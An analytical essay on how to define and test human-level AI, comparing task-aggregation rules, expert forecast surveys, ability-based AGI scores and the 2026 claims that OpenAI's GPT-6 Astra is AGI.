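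The official may also prefer the worse memo because it seems more plausible. Adding judges reduces the effect of random mistakes, but if the judges share a bias towards the worse memo, it also makes the majority more likely to choose that memo. If each judge independently has a 40 per cent chance of picking the better memo, a majority of three judges picks it 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it only about 2 per cent of the time.

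In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. It turned out to be one of the best moves of the match, and AlphaGo won the game. Ismail's requirement that experts not judge a superhuman strategy to be below average might have counted against AlphaGo at that moment. The commentators could correct themselves because the game ended the same day with a clear winner.

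Later outcomes can correct judges in other fields too, but rarely so well. The city has only one housing market, so if it builds near the stations and rents fall, nobody can see what would have happened under the tax. A recession might have brought rents down anyway. The comparison would be much better if 40 similar towns each agreed to follow one of the two advisers, chosen at random. But few governments would agree to that, and it wouldn't work for advice about a war or a currency.

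Forecasts give quicker feedback. The city could ask each adviser for the probability of many specific events, such as rents in a certain district falling by March, and score them with the Brier score, the average of

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A clerk can calculate this without understanding housing. If events have an 80 per cent chance of happening, an adviser who always says 80 per cent will average 0.16 and one who always says 70 per cent will average 0.17. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the city would need about 500 unrelated events. Only the forecasts about the policy it adopts can be scored, and an adviser can be excellent at predicting rents without having any good ideas for lowering them.

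Another remedy is for experts to learn from the system until they can judge its work. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in 2023 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. They looked inside the program for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these ideas and studied AlphaZero's answers, and all four then did better on new puzzles. Practice alone might explain part of the improvement, and four players is a very small sample, but the result suggests that even the best humans can learn from a superhuman system.

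The number theorists who worked through the quasi-Riemann proof did something similar, and could then explain why it mattered. But experts can learn only what people can grasp, so this method misses any of the system's abilities beyond that. It also depends on knowing that the system is right. Schut and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable because AlphaZero's wins had already shown its strength. If officials spent a month studying an AI's housing advice and then agreed with it more often, they might have learned something true about housing, or the AI might simply have persuaded them.

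## Combining many tasks into one verdict

A tester who has scored a system on many kinds of task must combine the results before calling it human-level. The method used to combine them can determine the verdict when the system does much better on some tasks than others, but it hardly matters when the system does about equally well on all of them.

### One system and three rules

Imagine a system that stands at the 99th percentile of skilled adults in programming, the 97th in translation, the 95th in legal research, the 60th in bookkeeping and the 20th in planning conferences. Three rules are common for turning results like these into a verdict:

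- **Average.** The mean of the five percentiles is (99 + 97 + 95 + 60 + 20) ÷ 5, or about 74, which is well above the median of 50.
- **Coverage.** The system reaches the 90th percentile on three of the five kinds of task, so its coverage at that level is 60 per cent.
- **Worst task.** The lowest result is the 20th percentile, so about four in five people who plan conferences do it better.

Published definitions use different rules and levels. Surveys of AI researchers ask about machines that beat human workers at every task. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires the 90th percentile on 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the five kinds of task above were the whole task set, the system would pass some definitions and fail others:

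| Definition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An average above the median | More than 50 | Passes, with 74 |
| OpenAI's charter, if "humans" means the median worker | Better than the median on most tasks | Passes, with 80% |
| Expert level of Morris and colleagues | 90th percentile on most tasks | Passes, with 60% |
| Exceptional level of Morris and colleagues | 99th percentile on most tasks | Fails, with 20% |
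| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th percentile on 90% of tasks | Fails, with 60% |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Better than human workers at every task | Fails on conference planning |

An average lets skill at programming make up for weakness at planning conferences, even though the programming skill doesn't help someone who needs a conference planned. The average also depends on the unit used to measure performance. Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile adds as many points as moving from the 50th to the 54th, but if performance is normally distributed, it takes about seven times as much improvement. If we convert the five percentiles to standard deviations, average those and convert back, the system is at the 85th percentile instead of the 74th.

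AI Impacts considers a standard similar to averaging, which would count a machine as human-level if it were competitive with a person overall, even if it had some superhuman skills and lacked some human ones. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might be superhuman by this standard.

Coverage records only whether each result reaches the threshold. A system at the 89th percentile on all five kinds of task would have zero coverage at the 90th, though many employers would prefer it to the lopsided one. Coverage and averages also depend on how the tester groups the tasks. If the tester splits conference planning into venues, catering, travel, speakers and schedules, and the lopsided system is at the 20th percentile on each, its average drops from 74 to 50 and its coverage from 60 to 33 per cent, though its abilities haven't changed.

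That kind of regrouping doesn't affect the worst-task rule, but the rule gets harder to pass as the list of tasks grows, because each new task may expose a weakness. It would get harder for people too. If people's skills at different kinds of task were independent, only one person in 32 would reach the median on all five, and only about one in 1,000 would reach it on ten. People's abilities do correlate, so the real shares would be higher, but they would still shrink as the list got longer.

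### Twenty steps in a row

All three rules treat tasks as separate, whereas in most jobs each task depends on the ones before it. If a job has 20 dependent steps and a system gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.95^20,

or about 36 per cent. A tester who scored the steps separately would report 95 per cent, while the client would get a usable result about one time in three.

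This assumes nobody catches the mistakes. If the system notices each failure and retries once, every step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole job 95 per cent of the time, provided the failures are random.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured success rates that can be used in this formula. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US database of occupations, and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI work from people experienced in those jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

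Twenty such tasks would make up 30 hours of work. A system with an 88 per cent success rate per task would complete all twenty 8 per cent of the time, and one with a 97 per cent rate would do so 54 per cent of the time. Few people get through a week without a mistake either, though they usually notice and fix theirs, so a tester should measure people on the whole job too. The forecast is also for work of "minimally sufficient quality", a much lower standard than the 90th percentile of professionals.

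### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, average scores across mental abilities instead of jobs. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10 per cent of the total, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

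| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

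GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story later and continuing to apply a user's correction from an earlier conversation. Few people have such a profile, and an adult who could do calculus but remembered nothing from yesterday would need medical care. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores may not describe the leading models of late 2026.

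Mertens and colleagues also found that AI has improved broadly across tasks instead of jumping ahead on a few narrow groups of them. This is compatible with the profile because they studied only tasks that a language model could attempt in text. A system can improve evenly across those tasks and still be very bad at following a film.

Critics disagree about whether strengths can hide weaknesses in this score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets exceptional performance in one area conceal a complete absence of ability in another. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, reads the same framework as one in which strengths can't mask severe deficits. Both are partly right, because a system needs full marks for every ability to reach the pass mark of 100 per cent, but at any lower score strengths can make up for weaknesses.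 GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and so would a very different assistant that got 5.7 out of 10 for every ability.

Chojecki's own scale covers ten characteristics of AI agents, such as planning, memory and the ability to use tools, and combines them with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, this is

(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n),

which penalizes uneven profiles. For the system that plans conferences badly, it gives 64 instead of 74. For GPT-5's ten scores it gives zero, because one of them is zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for memory storage instead of nothing, its geometric mean would have been about 39 per cent, while its ordinary average would have gone up by a tenth of a point. A rule that reacts this strongly to a trace of an ability is too sensitive to small errors in the test. It seems better to report the average and also require a minimum for each ability, and Chojecki does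 add minimum levels for memory, retrieval and reasoning.

Equal weighting also involves a choice, because the way abilities are grouped into domains determines how much each one counts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and also takes a plain mean over cognitive domains, but it scores visual processing, smell, touch and movement together as one sensory and motor domain. Hendrycks and colleagues give vision a tenth of the total and leave out touch and movement.

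The 100 per cent standard is also stricter than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues include abilities that many but not all educated people have, such as keeping a musical beat, so a professor who can't keep one would score below 100 per cent. They avoid making the standard even stricter by leaving out specialized professional knowledge. They call their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and say that the score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

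### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts asks researchers directly about the whole economy in its surveys. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

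The dates below are the years by which the averaged forecasts reach a 50 per cent chance. The latest round comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

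The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could do every task could do every occupation, or come very close, so machines should master all occupations at about the same time as all tasks, or earlier. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

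That request may explain part of the gap, because it makes respondents think of the hardest cases. Someone who has just thought of a midwife or a head of state will probably give a later date than someone who has been asked about "every task" and thinks of the tasks in AI tests. People may also see a job as a long series of tasks with someone responsible for the result, and a series is more likely to fail than any single task in it. Both explanations are guesses, but a survey could test the first by leaving out the request for half of the respondents.

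The dates are much closer together when the threshold is a 10 per cent chance. In 2023 the averaged forecasts reached that threshold by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When researchers were asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, their answers reached 50 per cent after 34 years. When they were asked for the year by which it would have a certain chance, 50 per cent came after 17 years. Both columns of the table include both forms of the question, so this doesn't explain the gap between them, but it is a reason not to take any of these dates very literally.

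AI Impacts collected the newest figures in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10 per cent, with 1,580 respondents remaining after screening. It also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

### Ninety per cent of every office job

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed definition. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute also puts the questions to "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

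In the survey of April and May 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional as of 2025. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks that these professionals perform.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

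This definition combines two of the rules. It requires 90 per cent coverage of the tasks within each occupation, and it judges the system by its worst occupation. Suppose there are 100 occupations with ten tasks each, and a system reaches the required level on 98 per cent of the 1,000 tasks. If its 20 failures are spread over 20 occupations, it passes, because it still does nine out of ten tasks in each. If they fall in pairs in ten occupations, it fails, because it does only eight out of ten tasks in each of those, even though its overall coverage is the same.

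A system that passes might still not replace many people. It may fail at a tenth of the tasks in every job, and an employer wouldn't normally pay five times a worker's cost for it. The AI Impacts question requires machines to be cheaper than people.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, their overall chance of AGI doesn't reach 50 per cent until sometime in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

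That is later than the 2042 date that AI researchers gave for every task, even though LEAP leaves out physical work, requires only 90% of the rest and allows a higher price. LEAP does set a higher standard within each occupation, since AI Impacts doesn't specify which workers the machines must beat. But this seems very unlikely to outweigh leaving out all the physical work in the economy. More likely, the two groups have different views about AI, or the form of the questions made their answers differ. A date from one survey therefore can't be used with the other survey's definition.

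The institute defines AGI differently in a footnote to its post, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition raises the required level from the 90th percentile to the best person, drops the limit on cost, and no longer requires the system to pass in every occupation. The panel presumably answered using the full criteria in the main text, so anyone who quotes the 2050 figure should quote those criteria with it.

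### What "virtually all" leaves out

Definitions of superintelligence often require a system to far exceed people at "virtually all" tasks. They have to allow some exceptions, since no system can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. AI Impacts adds that requiring AI to replace people in every useful skill is too high a standard, because some diners will always prefer a human waiter and this would make little difference.

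The word "virtually" doesn't limit which tasks a system may fail. If a list has 1,000 tasks and "virtually all" means 99 per cent, a system may fail ten of them. If those ten are spread randomly across jobs, about 82 per cent of jobs with 20 different tasks will include none of them. But if one of the ten is remembering what the client said last week, it will be needed in nearly every job that lasts longer than a week. A system with GPT-5's score for memory storage could pass nearly all the tasks on such a list and still need a person beside it all day.

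A verdict on many tasks can also leave some out without saying so. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects "broadly superhuman AI" by about the end of 2027. He means systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, and gives programming, filmmaking and politics as examples. He also says that replacing physical labour at scale would first require better robots, and then billions of them. About two-thirds of the tasks in US occupations can't be done remotely, according to Epoch AI's labels. That is too large an exception for "almost every field", so the claim makes more sense if it excludes physical work.

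Anyone claiming that a system meets such a standard could fix most of this by listing the excluded tasks before the test, with a reason for each. Good reasons include a limit on how well anyone can do the task, or a preference for having a human do it. The system's failure at a task is not a good reason, and without a list made in advance, nobody can tell whether that was why the task was excluded. The claim should also specify whether the percentage counts tasks, working hours or wages. The AI Futures Project's 95 per cent of remote jobs is a cruder standard than "virtually all", but people can check whether a system has met it.

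### Is breadth a fair demand?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that invites you to try its new AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that the AI is human-level and that most people can't do those things either.

No one person can do everything that people do, so it seems odd to require this of a machine before calling it human-level. Few people can do research in quantum physics, and most of those who can are unable to interpret from Japanese or set a bone. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues made the point that no individual passes such a test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) lists their comment among the claims that AGI has already arrived.

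Yampolskiy goes further and denies that people are generally intelligent. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Programs can extract passwords from the sound of typing, or predict from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke, and he thinks no unaided person could learn to do these things. Under his definition, human-level AI differs from AGI, and AGI is the same as superintelligence because it could learn everything learnable. Most people who use the term "AGI" mean something much less demanding.

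He also borrows a thought experiment from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a scrambled but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, yet LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A program with no built-in assumption about which pixels are neighbours would do equally well with the original or the scrambled order.

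LeCun also co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which argues that evolution specialized people for the tasks that mattered to their survival. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. They say people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks they can't do.

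Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

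They are right, but their point matters less than they suggest for claims about human-level AI, which concern tasks that people do. Such a claim can be true or false even if those tasks are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. For example, a chess program that loses to Carlsen is below the top human level, even though Carlsen is weak by a computer's standards. Averaging over all possible tasks also produces verdicts that nobody would use. Yampolskiy calculates that the AI programs of 2020, if combined into one agent, would already have outperformed any person on average across all problem domains, yet that agent couldn't have run a shop.

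Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, much as Chollet does. They say that a definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that each existing definition fails at least one of these criteria. For example, they think nobody could assess the definition in OpenAI's charter, because the tester would have to keep adding tasks forever.

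Their own definition has the same problem, because someone still has to decide which tasks are important, draw a sample of them, and combine the learning speeds into a verdict. A system that learns tax law in an hour and never learns to comfort a frightened patient is difficult to judge for the same reason as one that stands at the 99th percentile on one task and the 20th on another. Their feasibility argument, that a system with limited energy can't be excellent at infinitely many tasks, is also weaker against definitions like that of Morris and colleagues, which requires only a wide range of tasks.

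A better defence of breadth rests on Yampolskiy's observation that the skills of different people can't easily be pooled in one person, but can, at least in theory, be pooled in one AI. A hospital employs surgeons, accountants and cooks because no employee can do all of their jobs. If a company proposes to use copies of one model throughout the hospital, it is reasonable to ask whether that model can.

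A comparison with a single person has to require a narrower range of abilities, because one person can't be expected to know both Japanese and surgery. It can fairly include abilities that nearly every surgeon, interpreter and cook has, such as learning a colleague's name, following a conversation in a noisy room, and remembering on Friday what they agreed on Monday. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for one of these abilities.

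## Testing the claim that human-level AI arrived in 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also said of AGI that month: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

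Brockman was more guarded when journalists pressed him. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the launch briefing, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that it is now a marketing term. Huang was already telling people that the industry had "achieved AGI" before Astra came out, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, so his view didn't depend on Astra. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and OpenAI sells Astra, so both men gain if customers believe them. They could still be right, but testing their claims requires measurements.

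### What is known about Astra

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's. It found that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed tests. It cited only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. Other proposed tests need a body, such as the coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

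OpenAI reports widely varying scores for Astra, including 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores can show whether Astra is human-level only if people have taken the same tests. Astra's 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 is not comparable with the 72.4 per cent that computer-science students scored on OSWorld, because 2.0 is a newer version of the test. The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

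The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where people took the same test. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. One of the game designers, Lukas Donkers, had already told Push to Talk while the test was still unsolved, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI." The games test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules, which an AGI would need to do. They don't test other abilities, such as drafting a contract or calming an angry customer.

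Some of OpenAI's most impressive results did not come from Astra. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced its Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped translate the proof into formal code and check it. The 722 mathematics manuscripts of October also came from an unreleased model. These results are evidence of what OpenAI can build, but claims about Astra have to be based on Astra's own work.

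### Eight tasks out of ten

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Brundage bet that AI would manage eight and Marcus bet that it wouldn't, so neither could choose the tasks to favor his own side.

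Seven of the tasks are things that a capable person or specialist can do:

- follow a new film;
- understand a new novel;
- learn a new video game within hours;
- write short biographies without inventing facts;
- write legal briefs without inventing cases;
- produce 10,000 lines of code without bugs;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three tasks are to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did all seven tasks in the first group would still need to do one of these three to reach eight. Most people would fail too, so the list sets a much higher standard than "human-level" usually implies.

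Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging for the video-game task, although those games are small puzzles on a grid. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the translation task, but a Cambridge team found that the formal code didn't match the written paper. Even a correct translation of one proof would be weak evidence, since the task is to translate any proof from the literature. For most of the other tasks, the main difficulty would be agreeing on judges.

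### Astra under the main definitions

A few definitions are easy to meet. The consultancy Forrester says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that AGI has arrived in its first stage, "competent AGI", in which a system works effectively in one domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over several days. Forrester published this description before Astra appeared, which counts in the description's favour. But a system that has to work in only one domain is hardly general, and ARC-AGI-3, which Forrester cites, doesn't involve days of work.

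In the table, "not measured" means the known results for Astra don't include what the definition requires. The last column gives the slot of the template (tasks, people, quality, conditions or share) that determines the verdict.

| Definition | Verdict for Astra | Evidence | Deciding slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester's competent AGI | Met, according to Forrester | Results such as ARC-AGI-3 | Tasks: one domain is enough |
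| Emerging level of Morris and colleagues | Met | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 | People: the unskilled |
| Competent level of Morris and colleagues | Not measured | No test covers most non-physical tasks | Tasks: no agreed list |
| OpenAI's charter, including physical work | Not met | About two-thirds of US work tasks can't be done remotely | Tasks |
| OpenAI's charter, remote work only | Not measured | No representative sample of remote work | People and quality: both unspecified |
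| Turing's imitation game | Not measured | Results only from earlier GPT models | Quality: resemblance to a person |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not measured | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing memories | Share: full marks on every ability |
| Chollet's efficiency of learning | Not measured | ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not earlier training | Conditions: prior knowledge and practice |
| Marcus and Brundage | Not measured | Partial evidence on two of ten tasks | Quality: three tasks need prize-winning work |
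| Forecasting Research Institute | Probably not met | No model passed more than 12% of GDPx | Share: 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation |
| AI Impacts surveys | Not met | Astra can't wash a patient or mend a roof | Share: every task |

The "not met" verdicts aren't equally secure. The verdict on the AI Impacts definition is safe, because a single failure is enough to show that the definition isn't met. If physical work counts under the charter, a system that did every remote task perfectly would still cover only about 34 per cent of tasks. Its share would also be less than half if measured by wages, because jobs that people can do entirely from home pay about 46 per cent of US wages.

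The verdict on the Forecasting Research Institute's definition is weaker because human professionals haven't taken GDPx under the same marking, and safety filters may have lowered Astra's score. Still, 12 per cent is so far below 90 that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Astra may well be better than a typical professional at paperwork that someone has already specified. GPT-5.5 won or tied 85 per cent of such comparisons with professionals on GDPval, and Astra, its successor, is unlikely to do much worse. This is evidence for Brockman's side, but it covers only one kind of remote work.

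The missing measurement for remote work wouldn't be very expensive. OpenAI could draw 400 tasks at random from a long list of remote work, hire a professional to do each one, and have three experts blindly compare the professional's work with Astra's. At GDPval's average times, the professionals would need about 2,700 hours and the judges about 2,200, which together is roughly two and a half years of work for one person. The margin of error on the share of tasks that Astra won would be about 5 percentage points. The list would have the usual biases, but we would learn far more about "most economically valuable work" than we would from another mathematics score.

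### Why 2026?

The date is the hardest part of Huang's and Brockman's claims about AGI to defend. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came when machines learned language. He tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system trained to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. For him, a system can be general even if it does many things badly. By this standard Astra is AGI, but chatbots had already reached AGI by 2023.

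Other researchers want more than Astra offers. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster. That alone wouldn't count against calling Astra human-level, but he also thinks it lacks a creative spark.

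The claim that AGI arrived in September 2026 requires a definition that Astra meets and earlier models don't. The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closest to providing one, since Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8. But its creators say that passing it isn't enough to count as AGI. Someone could also set a threshold on a broad sample of work that Astra passes and GPT-5.5 fails. This would be a respectable argument if they chose the threshold before seeing the scores, but neither Huang nor Brockman has made it.

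### Newer models and bigger claims

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was soon no longer unusual. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. If a score near 100 per cent showed that a system was AGI, three companies would have built AGI within three months. These scores may also depend on the harness, as Astra's did.

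A perfect score doesn't guarantee that people will find a model more useful. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but thinks it became less useful in many ways, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it concerns ordinary work, which the ARC-AGI-3 games don't cover.

El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Musk said superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He didn't name a model or give evidence. LeCun replied that still no car could drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

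Driving can't be done over the internet, so LeCun's example wouldn't count against a claim limited to work at a computer. But Musk didn't limit his claim that way, and superintelligence normally covers virtually all tasks. The proof could support a claim about mathematics, since Claude and a mathematician together did something no mathematician had managed.

On 1 December Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). OpenAI hasn't released these models, so nobody outside the company can test the claim.

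### Who wrote the definition, and who checks it

If several definitions give different verdicts, someone has to choose among them, and the choice may matter more than the test scores. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a way to examine definitions before anyone uses them for a public decision. He rates each one low, partial or high on five questions:

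1. Could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
2. Does the definition require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance?
3. Is it clear whether the system must act on its own?
4. Is the standard of comparison precise?
5. Will the definition mean the same thing in a few years?

He doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide which weakness a definition has.

| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Precise comparison | Stable |
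|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

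A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat a stake in the verdict as proof of error. A company can write a good definition of AGI, just as a carmaker can write a good safety standard, but the public has reason to want someone else to certify that a system meets it.

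He applies the framework to an argument he constructed from the debates of 2023 to 2025, that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Comparing AI with a well-educated adult makes the argument sound demanding, but "many" lets the speaker choose the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same adult as their standard but require a match on every ability. The systems of the time met this argument's standard but not theirs. Huang's and Brockman's statements are harder to analyze because they don't even specify the adult.

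Aguilera Briones admits that he chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. He gave 13 partials, 8 highs and 4 lows. A second person who assigned the same 25 ratings at random would agree with him about 40 per cent of the time, so a useful check would have to find much more agreement. Some ratings are also debatable, such as the charter's "partial" for its standard of comparison, which seems generous for a definition that refers only to "humans".

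His verdicts also rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. He denied that systems had reached AGI partly because the best competition entry solved only 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, although competition entries face tighter computing limits. Anyone reusing his questions for newer systems has to update the answers.

Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that regulate AI with definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in one Latin American index receive about 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI but produce about 6.6 per cent of world output. He thinks each country needs enough expertise to challenge an imported definition and refuse changes that don't suit the country, but doesn't need a definition of its own. He discloses that this would also help his own research programme.

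### The contract that used to depend on AGI

For several years, deciding that AGI had arrived could have had large financial consequences, because OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft only until AGI was reached. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019. In 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. That test measures commercial success more than ability, since a mediocre system with a billion subscribers might pass it and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away would fail.

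In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so (Microsoft, 2025), which gave both companies a financial stake in the panel's decision.

The present terms date from April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more cautious because the companies haven't said whether the expert panel still has a role.

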